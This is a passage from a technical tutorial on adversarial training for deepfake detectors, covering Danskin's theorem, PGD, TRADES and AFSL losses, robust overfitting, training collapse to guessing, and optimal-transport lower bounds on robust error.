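Gradient descent needs the gradient of φ with respect to the weights. The difficulty is that the worst perturbation δ* depends on the weights too, so the chain rule seems to require a second term for how δ* moves when θ changes. Danskin's theorem removes that term. If δ* is the only perturbation that attains the maximum, then

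$$\nabla_\theta\, \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

with δ* treated as a constant. The trainer finds the worst perturbation, forgets how the search found it, and takes the ordinary gradient at that point.

The second term vanishes because δ* maximizes the loss over *S*. If δ* is inside *S*, the slope of the loss with respect to δ is zero at δ*. If δ* is on the edge of *S*, the loss may still slope upwards, but only in directions that leave the set. In either case, a small shift of δ* within *S* doesn't change the loss to first order.

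We can check this directly for a linear detector. Its worst-case loss on a fake, given in the opening section, is ln(1 + e^(ε‖*w*‖₁ − *w*·*x*)). The gradient of this loss with respect to *w* is −(1 − *p*)(*x* − ε sign(*w*)), where *p* is the score of the perturbed input. The perturbed input is *x* − ε sign(*w*), so ordinary training on it would compute the same gradient.

Differentiating through ten PGD steps would require storing all ten passes and computing second derivatives. With sign steps, it would also add nothing to the gradient, because a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so PGD ends at the same perturbation. The gradient therefore doesn't reflect how a larger change in the weights would flip some signs and lead PGD to a different perturbation, which may help make catastrophic overfitting possible.

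### One outer step by hand

Take the two-input detector again, with *w* = (2, −1) and the fake *x* = (0.6, 0.2). At ε = 0.1 the worst perturbation turned the input into (0.5, 0.3), with a raw score of 0.7 and a loss of 0.403. The detector gives this input a probability of 0.668, so the gradient of the loss is −0.332 × (0.5, 0.3), or about (−0.166, −0.100). With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are

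$$w = (2,\,-1) + (0.166,\,0.100) = (2.166,\,-0.900)$$

The signs of the weights haven't changed, so (−0.1, +0.1) is still the worst perturbation. The raw score at (0.5, 0.3) is now 0.813, and the worst-case loss has fallen from 0.403 to about 0.367. The loss on the unperturbed fake has also fallen, from 0.313 to 0.283.

An ordinary step on the unperturbed fake, with the same learning rate, would have given the weights (2.161, −0.946) and a worst-case loss of 0.372. It would have raised both the clean score and ‖*w*‖₁, which measures how far an attacker can move the raw score, by 0.108. The adversarial step raises the clean score by 0.119 but ‖*w*‖₁ by only 0.066. One step makes little difference, but over thousands of adversarial steps the detector learns to rely less on inputs that an attacker can exploit.

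### When the maximum is approximate or not unique

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum, so Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a deep network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this and adds that the training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues partly justify the update by noting that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller set around it. The update is therefore correct for an attacker confined to that set, but it may do nothing about a higher maximum elsewhere.

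A poor search can also stall training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the gradient at a suboptimal point can be zero even when the worst-case loss could still fall. Something similar happens when a weak search leaves the detector 99.99% confident that a fake is fake. The factor that shrinks the input gradient at high confidence also shrinks the weight update, so the detector learns almost nothing from the example, even if a better search would have found a perturbation that fooled it.

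Ties cause a different problem, because a step that lowers the loss at one worst-case perturbation can raise it at another. Suppose perturbations A and B both attain the maximum loss, and the gradient with respect to two weights is (1, 2) at A and (1, −2) at B. If the trainer finds only A and steps against its gradient with learning rate η, the weights change by (−η, −2η). The loss at A falls by 5η, but the loss at B, and therefore the worst-case loss, rises by 3η. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but doesn't prevent it. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses by η.

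Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any one maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. They proved that the loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but when maximisers tie, it can rise in both directions. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary, though the theorem itself is sound. For losses that are convex in the weights, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out, the gradient at any one maximiser is still a valid subgradient, and methods based on subgradients can converge without improving at every step. Deep networks aren't convex, so this assurance doesn't apply to them.

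Exact ties are presumably rare, but near-ties may not be, since PGD from many random starts tends to find separate peaks of similar height. To address this, Latorre and colleagues find several perturbations per input and combine their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this as a weighted average, with weights chosen to approximate the steepest descent of the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and was more stable than with PGD. But ordinary PGD training still did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a very common design, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. There is little reason yet to run the extra searches when training a deepfake detector.

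### The training loop

The whole procedure fits in a few lines. This version includes the clean loss, and dropping that term gives the original min-max objective.

```
start from the weights θ of a pre-trained detector
for each epoch:
    set the budget ε and the step size α
    for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
        # inner step: θ is frozen
        δ = random point in S(x)
        repeat K times:
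            g = gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
            δ = project(δ + α * sign(g)) onto S(x)

        # outer step: δ is frozen
        loss = L(f(x), y) + λ * L(f(x + δ), y)
        θ = θ − learning_rate * (gradient of loss with respect to θ)

    attack the held-out inputs at the final budget
    if robust accuracy is the best so far, save θ
return the saved θ
```

In many libraries, backpropagation during the search for a perturbation also adds to the stored gradients of the detector's weights. It is easy to forget to clear these before the outer step, and the update then includes gradients from every intermediate perturbation.

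The loop has no restarts within a batch. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in them, because each example gets a new random start the next time it comes up. In their runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on the perturbed examples fell steadily, which suggests the updates worked despite the gaps in the theory.

### Adding the clean loss

Training only on perturbed examples matches the min-max objective exactly. In principle it also takes care of clean inputs, since δ = 0 is in *S* and the worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss. In practice clean accuracy often suffers, so many trainers minimise

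$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

The perturbed examples influence training more than the value of λ suggests, because the detector gets them wrong more often. In the opening section's linear example, the perturbation lowered a fake's score from 87% to about 6%. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the raw score is 0.13 for the clean version and 0.94 for the perturbed one. At λ = 1, the perturbed version therefore contributes about seven times as much to the gradient, while at λ = 0.1 the two contribute similar amounts. This may be why 0.1 worked best for F-SAT, the frequency-band method for voice recordings. However, F-SAT used very small perturbations, so 0.1 may not suit a detector trained against larger ones.

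Cui and colleagues used equal weights for their mel-spectrogram method and didn't compare other values. They also had to balance the classes, because their training set contained 75,708 real recordings and 633,354 fakes. They repeated the real recordings until there were three for every five fakes, then multiplied the loss on fakes by 0.6, which gave both classes the same total weight. Without this correction, a detector trained on hard examples can lower its loss by predicting the larger class more often.

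Replacing the worst-case term with heavy random distortion didn't help. Training on the same kinds of noise, speed and volume changes as in the distortion test raised the error rate on clean recordings from 1.19% to 2.33%. Even on distorted recordings, the error rate rose from 3.57% to 4.68%. This is odd, and may be due more to how strongly the training data was distorted than to augmentation in general.

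### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a different second term. (They are not the F-SAT team.) Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

They write 1/λ for the multiplier β, so their λ works in the opposite direction from the one above. The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second compares the detector's score on the perturbed input with its score on the clean input, and ignores the true label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes this comparison as a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a detector that scores the clean input *p* and the perturbed one *q*, it equals

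$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

In the worked example, the unperturbed fake has *p* = 0.731 before the update and the perturbed one has *q* = 0.668, which gives a divergence of about 0.009. With β = 6, the total loss is 0.313 + 0.055 = 0.369 after rounding. A fake scored at 10% both before and after the perturbation would have a divergence of zero, even though the detector is wrong both times. Only the first term of the loss pushes that score towards the correct label. The second term keeps the score stable under perturbation, which moves the decision boundary away from the training examples.

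The inner search now maximises the divergence instead of the loss. The divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0 and its gradient there is zero, so a sign step from that point would leave δ unchanged. TRADES therefore starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The second term doesn't use labels, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled media, which could suit a platform with millions of uploads of unverified origin.

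The theory behind TRADES splits the robust error into inputs that the detector already gets wrong and inputs that it gets right but that lie within reach of the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two with a line cut into strips of width ε, with alternating labels. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points but fails on every attacked one, because the next strip is always within reach. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, attacked or not, so its robust error is lower. As β grows, TRADES moves towards the second classifier. If the traces in a fake are as fragile as the earlier sections suggest, a large β could push a deepfake detector towards giving every input the same score, because that makes the second term zero.

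Their tests on CIFAR-10 show how β affects a ResNet-18:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and increases robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and increases robust accuracy by only 1. The recommended range of 1 to 10 is based on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a deepfake detector needs its own test over a wider range.

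On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 47.0% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) later showed that PGD training reaches 57.7% under the same attack if one keeps the best version of the network from partway through training. TRADES had benefited from the same choice. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Measuring robustness also requires extra care with TRADES, as *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) discusses.

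### Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, designed an outer loss for deepfake detectors in particular. Their method, AFSL, compares the detector's features instead of its scores. Let *h* be the features of a clean input, *h*_adv those of its perturbed version, and *h*_real and *h*_fake those of a real and a fake clean input that form a pair. The loss is

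$$L_{\text{class}} + \big(1-\cos(h,\,h_{\text{adv}})\big) + 0.1\,\cos(h_{\text{real}},\,h_{\text{fake}})$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

1. The classification loss is a form of cross-entropy on clean inputs, adjusted for unequal numbers of real and fake examples.
2. The adversarial similarity loss turns the features of a perturbed input back towards those of the clean original. As in TRADES, this term uses no label.
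3. The similarity regularisation loss turns the features of real and fake inputs away from each other, with a tenth of the weight.

Because the cosine ignores length, an encoder can't lower the second term by rescaling its features, as it could in feature-space training with a fixed budget. However, the method links the two steps less closely, because Khan and colleagues generate the perturbations with five steps of PGD, which normally raises the classification loss, while the outer step reduces an angle. The perturbation that raises the loss most needn't be the one that changes the features' direction most, so Danskin's theorem wouldn't cover this combination even with a perfect search.

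The main tests of AFSL used RealForensics, a video detector that first learns from footage of real people talking. The training data came from FaceForensics++, which has 1,000 real and 4,000 fake videos. The detector was trained on three of the dataset's four forgery methods and tested on the fourth, and the AUC was averaged over all four choices. The table below compares AFSL with standard adversarial training and TRADES. The "robust white-box" attack, from Hussain and colleagues, survives compression. StatAttack makes the statistics of a fake resemble those of a real image, and the universal attack uses one perturbation for many inputs.

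| Attack | No defence | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | AFSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.4% | 84.0% | 89.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.1% | 73.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| Robust white-box | 1.4% | 79.5% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 82.8% |
| StatAttack | 0.0% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 73.9% |
| Universal | 0.0% | 66.9% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Black-box | 36.8% | 80.5% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

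An AUC near zero means the attacks reversed the ranking almost completely, with fakes scored as more real than the real videos. All three defences prevent this. AFSL outperforms standard adversarial training by 11 points on unattacked videos, its largest lead, and by 7 under PGD.

The margins between the defences may be unreliable. With standard adversarial training, AUC was higher under two of the attacks than with no attack. An attack optimised to harm the detector shouldn't improve its AUC, so those attacks were probably weak, or the figures are uncertain by at least a point or two.

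AFSL also scored highest in most other tests. On two datasets whose fakes were made with face-swapping methods absent from training, its AUC under PGD was 83.6% (DeeperForensics) and 81.7% (FaceShifter), against 78.0% and 79.3% for TRADES. AFSL's lead was smaller for detectors that classify single frames. With XceptionNet, accuracy under PGD was 81.7% for AFSL, 80.8% for TRADES and 76.0% for standard adversarial training. With MesoNet, a much smaller network, TRADES scored slightly higher than AFSL under Carlini–Wagner (77.1% against 76.9%) and StatAttack (73.7% against 72.6%).

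Khan and colleagues also tested AFSL without its third term, which separates real from fake features. The AUC under PGD fell by 2 to 3 points on both datasets, to 81.3% on DeeperForensics and 79.1% on FaceShifter. This is better than TRADES on DeeperForensics and about equal on FaceShifter, so comparing features instead of scores has no consistent advantage by itself. Someone already training with TRADES could add the third term with almost no extra computation, since it needs only clean features.

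### Where to start, and how fast to raise ε

A warm start means beginning adversarial training with pretrained weights. A randomly initialised network can't yet recognise forgeries, so the perturbations that most increase its loss are close to arbitrary, and using PGD to find them wastes computation.

Recent detectors start from trained weights, though not always a detector's. Cui and colleagues started from the speech recogniser Whisper, while Khan and colleagues started RealForensics from weights trained on lip-reading videos and their single-frame networks from publicly released deepfake detectors. Neither group compared this with starting from random weights under otherwise equal conditions. Khan and colleagues list a version of AFSL without RealForensics that scored 78.3% under PGD instead of 80.7%, but they say every method used the pre-trained weights, so it is unclear what that gap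 measures.

A good clean detector brings its own difficulty. At 8/255 its scores on perturbed fakes may start out near zero. A fake scored at 1% has a loss of 4.6, while one scored at 50% has a loss of only 0.69. The quickest way to lower such losses is to become unsure about everything, which destroys what the detector knew. Starting with a small ε avoids that shock, because the first perturbed examples are only slightly harder than the clean ones. The usual schedule is linear:

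$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon_{\text{final}} \cdot \min\!\big(1,\; t/T\big)$$

where *t* is the current epoch and *T* is the length of the ramp. With a final budget of 8/255 and *T* = 10, the first epoch uses 0.8/255 and the fifth uses 4/255. The PGD step size should grow in proportion. If it stayed at 2/255, the first epoch's steps would be larger than the whole budget, and the search would only jump between the edges of the set.

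Direct evidence for ramping ε in deepfake detectors is missing. Cui and colleagues kept ε at 0.01 throughout, and no recent detector study seems to compare a ramp with a fixed budget. The argument for a ramp is reasonable and it adds little overhead, but if the final ε is large enough to erase the evidence of forgery, a ramp would only postpone the failure.

### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation. In training mode these layers compute both values from the current batch, while in evaluation mode they use running averages collected earlier. The inner search makes the choice of mode matter in two ways, though it is a minor detail in ordinary training.

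When batch normalization runs in training mode, every image in the batch affects the scores of the others. The search can then raise the loss on one image by changing the others, which an attacker who submits a single file can't do. Each pass also updates the running averages, often by moving them a tenth of the way towards the current batch's statistics. Ten search steps and one weight update move them eleven times, after which 69% of the average comes from one batch, compared with 10% in ordinary training. Much of that 69% comes from unfinished perturbations.

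It therefore makes sense to run the search in evaluation mode, so that it attacks the detector in the form people will use, and to switch to training mode for the weight update. The drawback is that the update trains a slightly different function, normalised with the current batch's statistics. A trainer who starts from a good detector can avoid this by staying in evaluation mode throughout. This fixes the running averages at their old values, which describe clean inputs and may suit perturbed ones poorly.

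There seems to be no published comparison of these options for a deepfake detector, so both are worth trying on held-out data. Whisper doesn't have the problem because it normalises each recording separately.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues found that training for too long harms adversarially trained networks, though it rarely does much harm in ordinary deep learning. After a certain point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. They call this robust overfitting. It develops more slowly than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step methods, and it also affects networks trained with full PGD.

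| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10 the best result came shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered this peak and didn't prevent the decline that followed. Larger networks peaked higher but also declined. Stronger weight penalties, blanking out image patches and blending pairs of images all reduced the decline, but none did better than stopping early.

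Early stopping requires held-out data, since choosing the best version on the test set makes the final score too optimistic. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the network that did best on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when the test set was used to choose the network, so a thousand examples were enough. For a video detector, the held-out examples should come from separate videos, and preferably from different people, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If training ramps up ε, every check should use the final ε, or the earliest versions will look the most robust.

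More data also helps. Rice and colleagues improved on early stopping alone only when they combined it with 500,000 extra images labelled by another network, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a network trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data peaked at around epoch 87 of 400, while one trained with 20 million generated images was best at the end of training. Generated images would only partly solve the problem for a deepfake detector, because they can supply any number of fakes but no examples of real images.

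Detector studies are inconsistent in how they handle when to stop training. Kawa and colleagues describe their training with several attacks as resistant to overfitting. Cui and colleagues trained for at most ten epochs and stopped if the error rate on validation data had not improved for five. Their risk of robust overfitting was probably low, because they made so few passes over about 709,000 different recordings. However, if they measured the error rate on clean recordings, their stopping rule could not have detected robust overfitting, because clean accuracy can improve while robustness declines.

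Khan and colleagues trained for 150 epochs on a few thousand videos, where the risk of overfitting is much higher, and they describe no stopping rule. Part of AFSL's lead could therefore come from standard adversarial training having run past its best point, which is the objection Rice and colleagues raised against TRADES. Checking this would take one more run of the baseline, with a robustness test on held-out videos after every epoch.

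## When training collapses to guessing

In some experiments, adversarial training fails before robust overfitting can occur, because the detector never learns to tell real images from fakes. The loss stays near the value for pure guessing, and the trained detector gives almost every image the same label. In other experiments, a similar procedure works almost perfectly. Two studies from May 2025 show this contrast.

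### General images

Zhang and colleagues (the team that lowered ε to 1/255 without success, not the teams behind F-SAT or TRADES) trained four detectors on two collections of images. The first has 360,000 photographs and 360,000 fakes made with ProGAN, an older generator. The second is a sample of the same size from GenImage, whose fakes come from eight generators. CNNSpot, the simplest detector, is a ResNet-50. UnivFD uses CLIP features, FreqNet uses high frequencies, and NPR uses the relationships between neighbouring pixels.

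They trained each detector with PGD, with TRADES and with RAT, which also adds random noise to the weights. That makes 24 runs, all tested at 8/255. In 14 of them, clean accuracy ended within two points of 50%. No run scored above 52.5% under PGD, but the runs failed in different ways:

| Detector and images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | PGD | 50.6% | 49.9% |
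| CNNSpot, ProGAN | TRADES | 50.1% | 6.5% |
| NPR, GenImage | PGD | 61.7% | 52.5% |
| FreqNet, GenImage | TRADES | 68.5% | 17.2% |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | PGD | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | TRADES | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | RAT | 98.3% | 0.2% |

The first row is a strict case of collapse, because the loss during PGD training fluctuated around 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a detector that scores every input at 50%. The second row differs slightly, because a detector with a constant output would stay near 50% under any attack. The fall to 6.5% means that the scores still varied with the input, probably very close to the threshold.

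UnivFD trained with TRADES or RAT didn't collapse. It still recognised unperturbed fakes but gained no resistance to PGD. UnivFD normally keeps CLIP frozen and trains only a small classifier on top. If these runs did the same, training could not make CLIP's features less sensitive. Starting from a more robust encoder didn't help much either. With a version of CLIP that another group had adversarially fine-tuned on general images, UnivFD classified 81% of clean ProGAN images correctly but only 3.4% under PGD. This was a harsh test because the attack budget was two to four times the one used for the fine-tuning.

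Zhang and colleagues tried the smaller budgets only on CNNSpot with ProGAN images. Trained with PGD at 4/255, the detector scored 50.87% on clean images and under PGD at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The identical scores almost certainly mean that it gave every image the same label.

Zhang and colleagues also adversarially trained a ResNet-50 to tell dogs from cats, and it learned. Neither a basic programming error nor a general difficulty with two-class problems is therefore likely to explain the collapse.

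### Faces

Sun and colleagues had much better results with faces. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides the picture into patches and relates them to each other. Both were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Every batch contained clean images and their PGD versions, weighted equally in the loss. Training lasted ten epochs at a very low learning rate of 0.000005.

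The real faces came from three datasets and the fakes from two. Without adversarial training, both networks classified at least 99.8% of clean images correctly in every dataset and none of the attacked ones. With adversarial training on all five datasets together, the results were:

| Dataset | True label | ResNet, clean | ResNet, attacked | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Real | 99.99% | 99.02% | 99.96% | 99.84% |
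| LFW | Real | 99.92% | 89.02% | 99.50% | 99.01% |
| Selfie | Real | 99.72% | 97.18% | 98.89% | 97.77% |
| SFHQ | Fake | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| SDFace | Fake | 82.53% | 70.77% | 85.02% | 75.78% |

A detector that always gave the same answer would score 100% on some rows and 0% on the others, so these two had clearly learned to separate the datasets. The strength of the attack is harder to judge because its description gives no ε. The undefended networks' score of 0% doesn't show that it was strong, since an ε of 1/255 pushed all four standard detectors below 1% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

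It is also unclear whether the networks had learned to recognise fakes. Each dataset has only one label, and datasets differ in sharpness, cropping and colour. Sun and colleagues tested this by training on one real and one fake dataset and testing on the other three. For the ResNet-50:

| Trained on | Tested on | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
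|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW and SFHQ | CelebA (real) | 94.35% | 1.58% | 0.55% |
| LFW and SFHQ | Selfie (real) | 41.36% | 11.05% | 6.37% |
| LFW and SFHQ | SDFace (fake) | 86.89% | 99.39% | 64.50% |
| CelebA and SDFace | LFW (real) | 100.0% | 95.96% | 21.23% |
| CelebA and SDFace | Selfie (real) | 28.77% | 92.03% | 48.13% |
| CelebA and SDFace | SFHQ (fake) | 100.0% | 1.50% | 0.00% |

After adversarial training, the first detector labeled nearly every unfamiliar face fake, and the second labeled nearly every one real. With real and fake weighted equally, clean accuracy on unseen datasets fell from 77% to 53% for the first and from 82% to 48% for the second. A detector that labels almost everything fake would score 64.5% on attacked SDFace images regardless of robustness, though Sun and colleagues present that result as a sign that robustness carried over to new data.

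The ViT's errors were less lopsided but still severe. After training on LFW and SFHQ, its clean accuracy dropped from 80% to 24% on CelebA and from 98% to 54% on SDFace. Both networks probably relied on broad differences between the training datasets that small perturbations can't erase but that don't indicate forgery in other datasets.

Sun and colleagues also saw training collapse when they moved from faces to DF-ImageNet, a collection of general photographs and diffusion-model fakes. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy from 99.28% to 67.62%, which was also its accuracy under attack. They report that the model gave every image the same label, either always real or always fake. They suggest that faces follow a regular pattern, which makes inconsistencies easier to find, while general images vary too much in content, background and lighting.

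The two studies differ in their images, starting weights, learning rates, loss functions and possibly budgets, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Comparisons within each study are more useful. Training recovered when Zhang and colleagues changed the task from detecting fakes to telling dogs from cats, and it failed when Sun and colleagues changed the images from faces to general scenes. In both cases the outcome depended on the evidence available in the images.

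### The mutual-information explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *Z* is the detector's features for a clean image and *Y* is the label, then *I*(*Z*; *Y*) is zero when the features reveal nothing about the label. With two equally common labels, it is at most ln 2. They write the features of the perturbed image as $\tilde Z = Z + \Delta Z$ and propose

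$$I(\tilde Z;Y) \approx I(Z;Y) + I(\Delta Z;Y\mid Z)$$

The first term on the right is the information in the clean features, and the second is what the perturbation adds. The estimate of the first term stayed near zero during training on fake detection, but it rose during training on dogs and cats. The researchers conclude that adversarial training destroys the information in the clean features.

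The estimate doesn't support so much, because they compute it as

$$I(Z;Y) \approx H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy loss}$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the labels, or ln 2 for balanced classes. A loss stuck at 0.69 therefore gives an estimate of zero automatically. The curve is the loss curve turned upside down, so it describes the collapse again without explaining it. Cross-entropy can also be high because the last layer uses the features badly. A better test would be to freeze the collapsed network and train a new classifier on its features. If the new classifier worked, the information would still be there.

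The second term has a worse problem. It is a conditional mutual information, which can never be negative, but its estimate is the clean loss minus the loss under attack. Any attack that raises the loss therefore makes the estimate negative. For example, if the clean loss is 0.3 and the attacked loss is 0.6, the estimate is −0.3.

The decomposition depends on an assumption that attacks are designed to break. The equation would be exact if its left side contained *Z* and Δ*Z* as a pair, but Zhang and colleagues replace the pair with its sum and assume that this loses no information about the label. Suppose *Z* is +1 for every fake and −1 for every real image, and the attacker chooses Δ*Z* = −*Z*. The sum is then always zero and carries no information about the label, even though the pair determines it completely.

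Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2026) replaced the computed perturbations with Gaussian noise of the same size in *Adversarial Mixture of Experts Post-Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, a follow-up with the same lead researcher. The detector learned normally, so noise alone is not enough to cause the collapse, and the search for the worst perturbation must matter. The worst perturbations could either leave no usable evidence or make training miss evidence that is still there.

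### A worked illustration

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose fakes (*y* = +1) and real images (*y* = −1) are equally common, and a detector measures 100 independent faint features. Each feature has a mean of +0.05 for fakes and −0.05 for real images, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so it is nearly useless alone. If the detector adds up all 100, the total averages +5 for fakes and −5 for real images, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Each average is two standard deviations from the threshold of zero, which gives a clean accuracy of 97.7%.

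An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 lowers each fake's features by 0.06, to a mean of −0.01, so their total averages −1. The attacker shifts the features of real images the opposite way, and accuracy falls to 34.5%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 would lower accuracy only to 97.4%, much as in the Gaussian experiment.

Choosing different weights can't rescue a linear detector. With weights *w* and a constant *b*, the margin under the worst perturbation is

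$$m = y\,(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The two classes are equally common, so the constant cancels on average and

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = 0.05\sum_j w_j - 0.06\sum_j |w_j| \;\le\; -0.01\sum_j |w_j| \;\le\; 0$$

The logistic loss is a convex function of the margin. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{-m})\big] \;\ge\; \ln\big(1+e^{-\mathbb{E}[m]}\big) \;\ge\; \ln 2$$

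Every linear detector has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2. Only a detector whose weights are all zero reaches that minimum, and it scores every input at 50%. A training run that collapses to guessing has therefore found the correct solution to the min-max problem.

A nonlinear detector does no better, because the attacker can lower each fake's features by 0.05 and raise each real image's by 0.05, which gives both classes exactly the same distribution. The trace in the discussion of pixel budgets vanishes in the same way, but here the difference between the classes is spread over many weak features.

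The situation changes if we add one coarse feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for fakes and −1 for real images. This feature alone is less accurate than the 100 faint ones together, but an ε of 0.06 hardly affects it.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Faint features, equal weights | 97.7% | 34.5% |
| Coarse feature alone | 84.1% | 82.6% |
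| All 101 features, best weights for clean data | 98.7% | 52.5% |

With the coarse feature available, the lowest possible worst-case loss is about 0.38. A detector with the best weights for clean data has a worst-case loss of about 1.8. Training can lower that to about 0.69 by shrinking all the weights together, which teaches the detector nothing. To reach 0.38, training has to remove the weights on the faint features and keep the weight on the coarse one. In this case, a run that stops at 0.69 has failed, although its loss curve could look just like the one from the first example.

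Differences between datasets may have given the faces in Sun and colleagues' experiments such coarse features. A coarse feature can be robust to perturbations without being good evidence of forgery, which may be why the detectors performed poorly on unseen faces.

### Limits that apply to every detector

The argument about identical distributions is a special case of a general bound in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019). If an attacker can turn two images, one from each class, into the same picture, no detector can classify both correctly. Finding the best way to pair up images across the whole dataset is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to match two distributions most efficiently.

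A pair costs 0 if the two images' perturbation sets overlap and 1 if they don't. Let *C* be the lowest average cost over all possible pairings. For balanced classes,

$$\text{lowest possible error} = \frac{1-C}{2}$$

Suppose the best pairing of 1,000 real and 1,000 fake images contains 300 overlapping pairs. Then *C* is 0.7, and every detector has a worst-case error of at least 15%. For Gaussian features like those in the illustration, Bhagoji and colleagues show that a linear detector is the best possible and that the attacker can erase any feature whose mean is smaller than the budget.

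*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extended the bound to the loss used in training. Its graph has a point for each image and a line between any real and fake image whose perturbation sets overlap. For two connected images, the worst-case probabilities that a detector gives to the correct labels add up to at most 1. The lowest average loss for an isolated pair is ln 2, with a probability of 1/2 for each image. If one fake overlaps with two real images, the lowest average loss is 0.64, with 1/3 for the fake and 2/3 for each real image.

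An image with no overlap can have a loss near zero. If isolated overlapping pairs make up only 30% of a balanced dataset, the lowest average loss is about 0.21. Overlap can therefore explain a loss stuck at 0.69 only if it affects nearly all the images.

Either bound is hard to apply to a deepfake collection because, at 8/255, two images overlap only if no colour value differs by more than 16 levels. Unrelated photographs and fakes almost never meet this condition, so the bound for the training images would be close to zero. The illustration has the same problem. Guessing is optimal for its 100 faint features, but the chance that any given real and fake sample overlap at ε = 0.06 is about one in 10^59, so a calculation on actual samples would show no conflict.

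A network could in principle memorise those samples and get a low training loss, but it would still guess on new ones. A low bound from a finite dataset therefore does not prove that a useful robust detector exists. The calculation is more informative for matched collections, such as photographs paired with a generator's reconstructions of them, where the paired images may differ by only a few levels.

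### When training misses a better detector

There is good evidence that adversarial training can fail when better solutions exist. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal compared their bound with PGD training on two-class versions of standard image datasets. Training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging at an l2 budget of 1.5, although according to their bound, guessing becomes optimal only at a far larger budget. The later study found that training came close to the lowest possible cross-entropy where robust classification was possible, but the gap widened at larger budgets. Changing the network's architecture helped close the gap, while changing its activation function made almost no difference.

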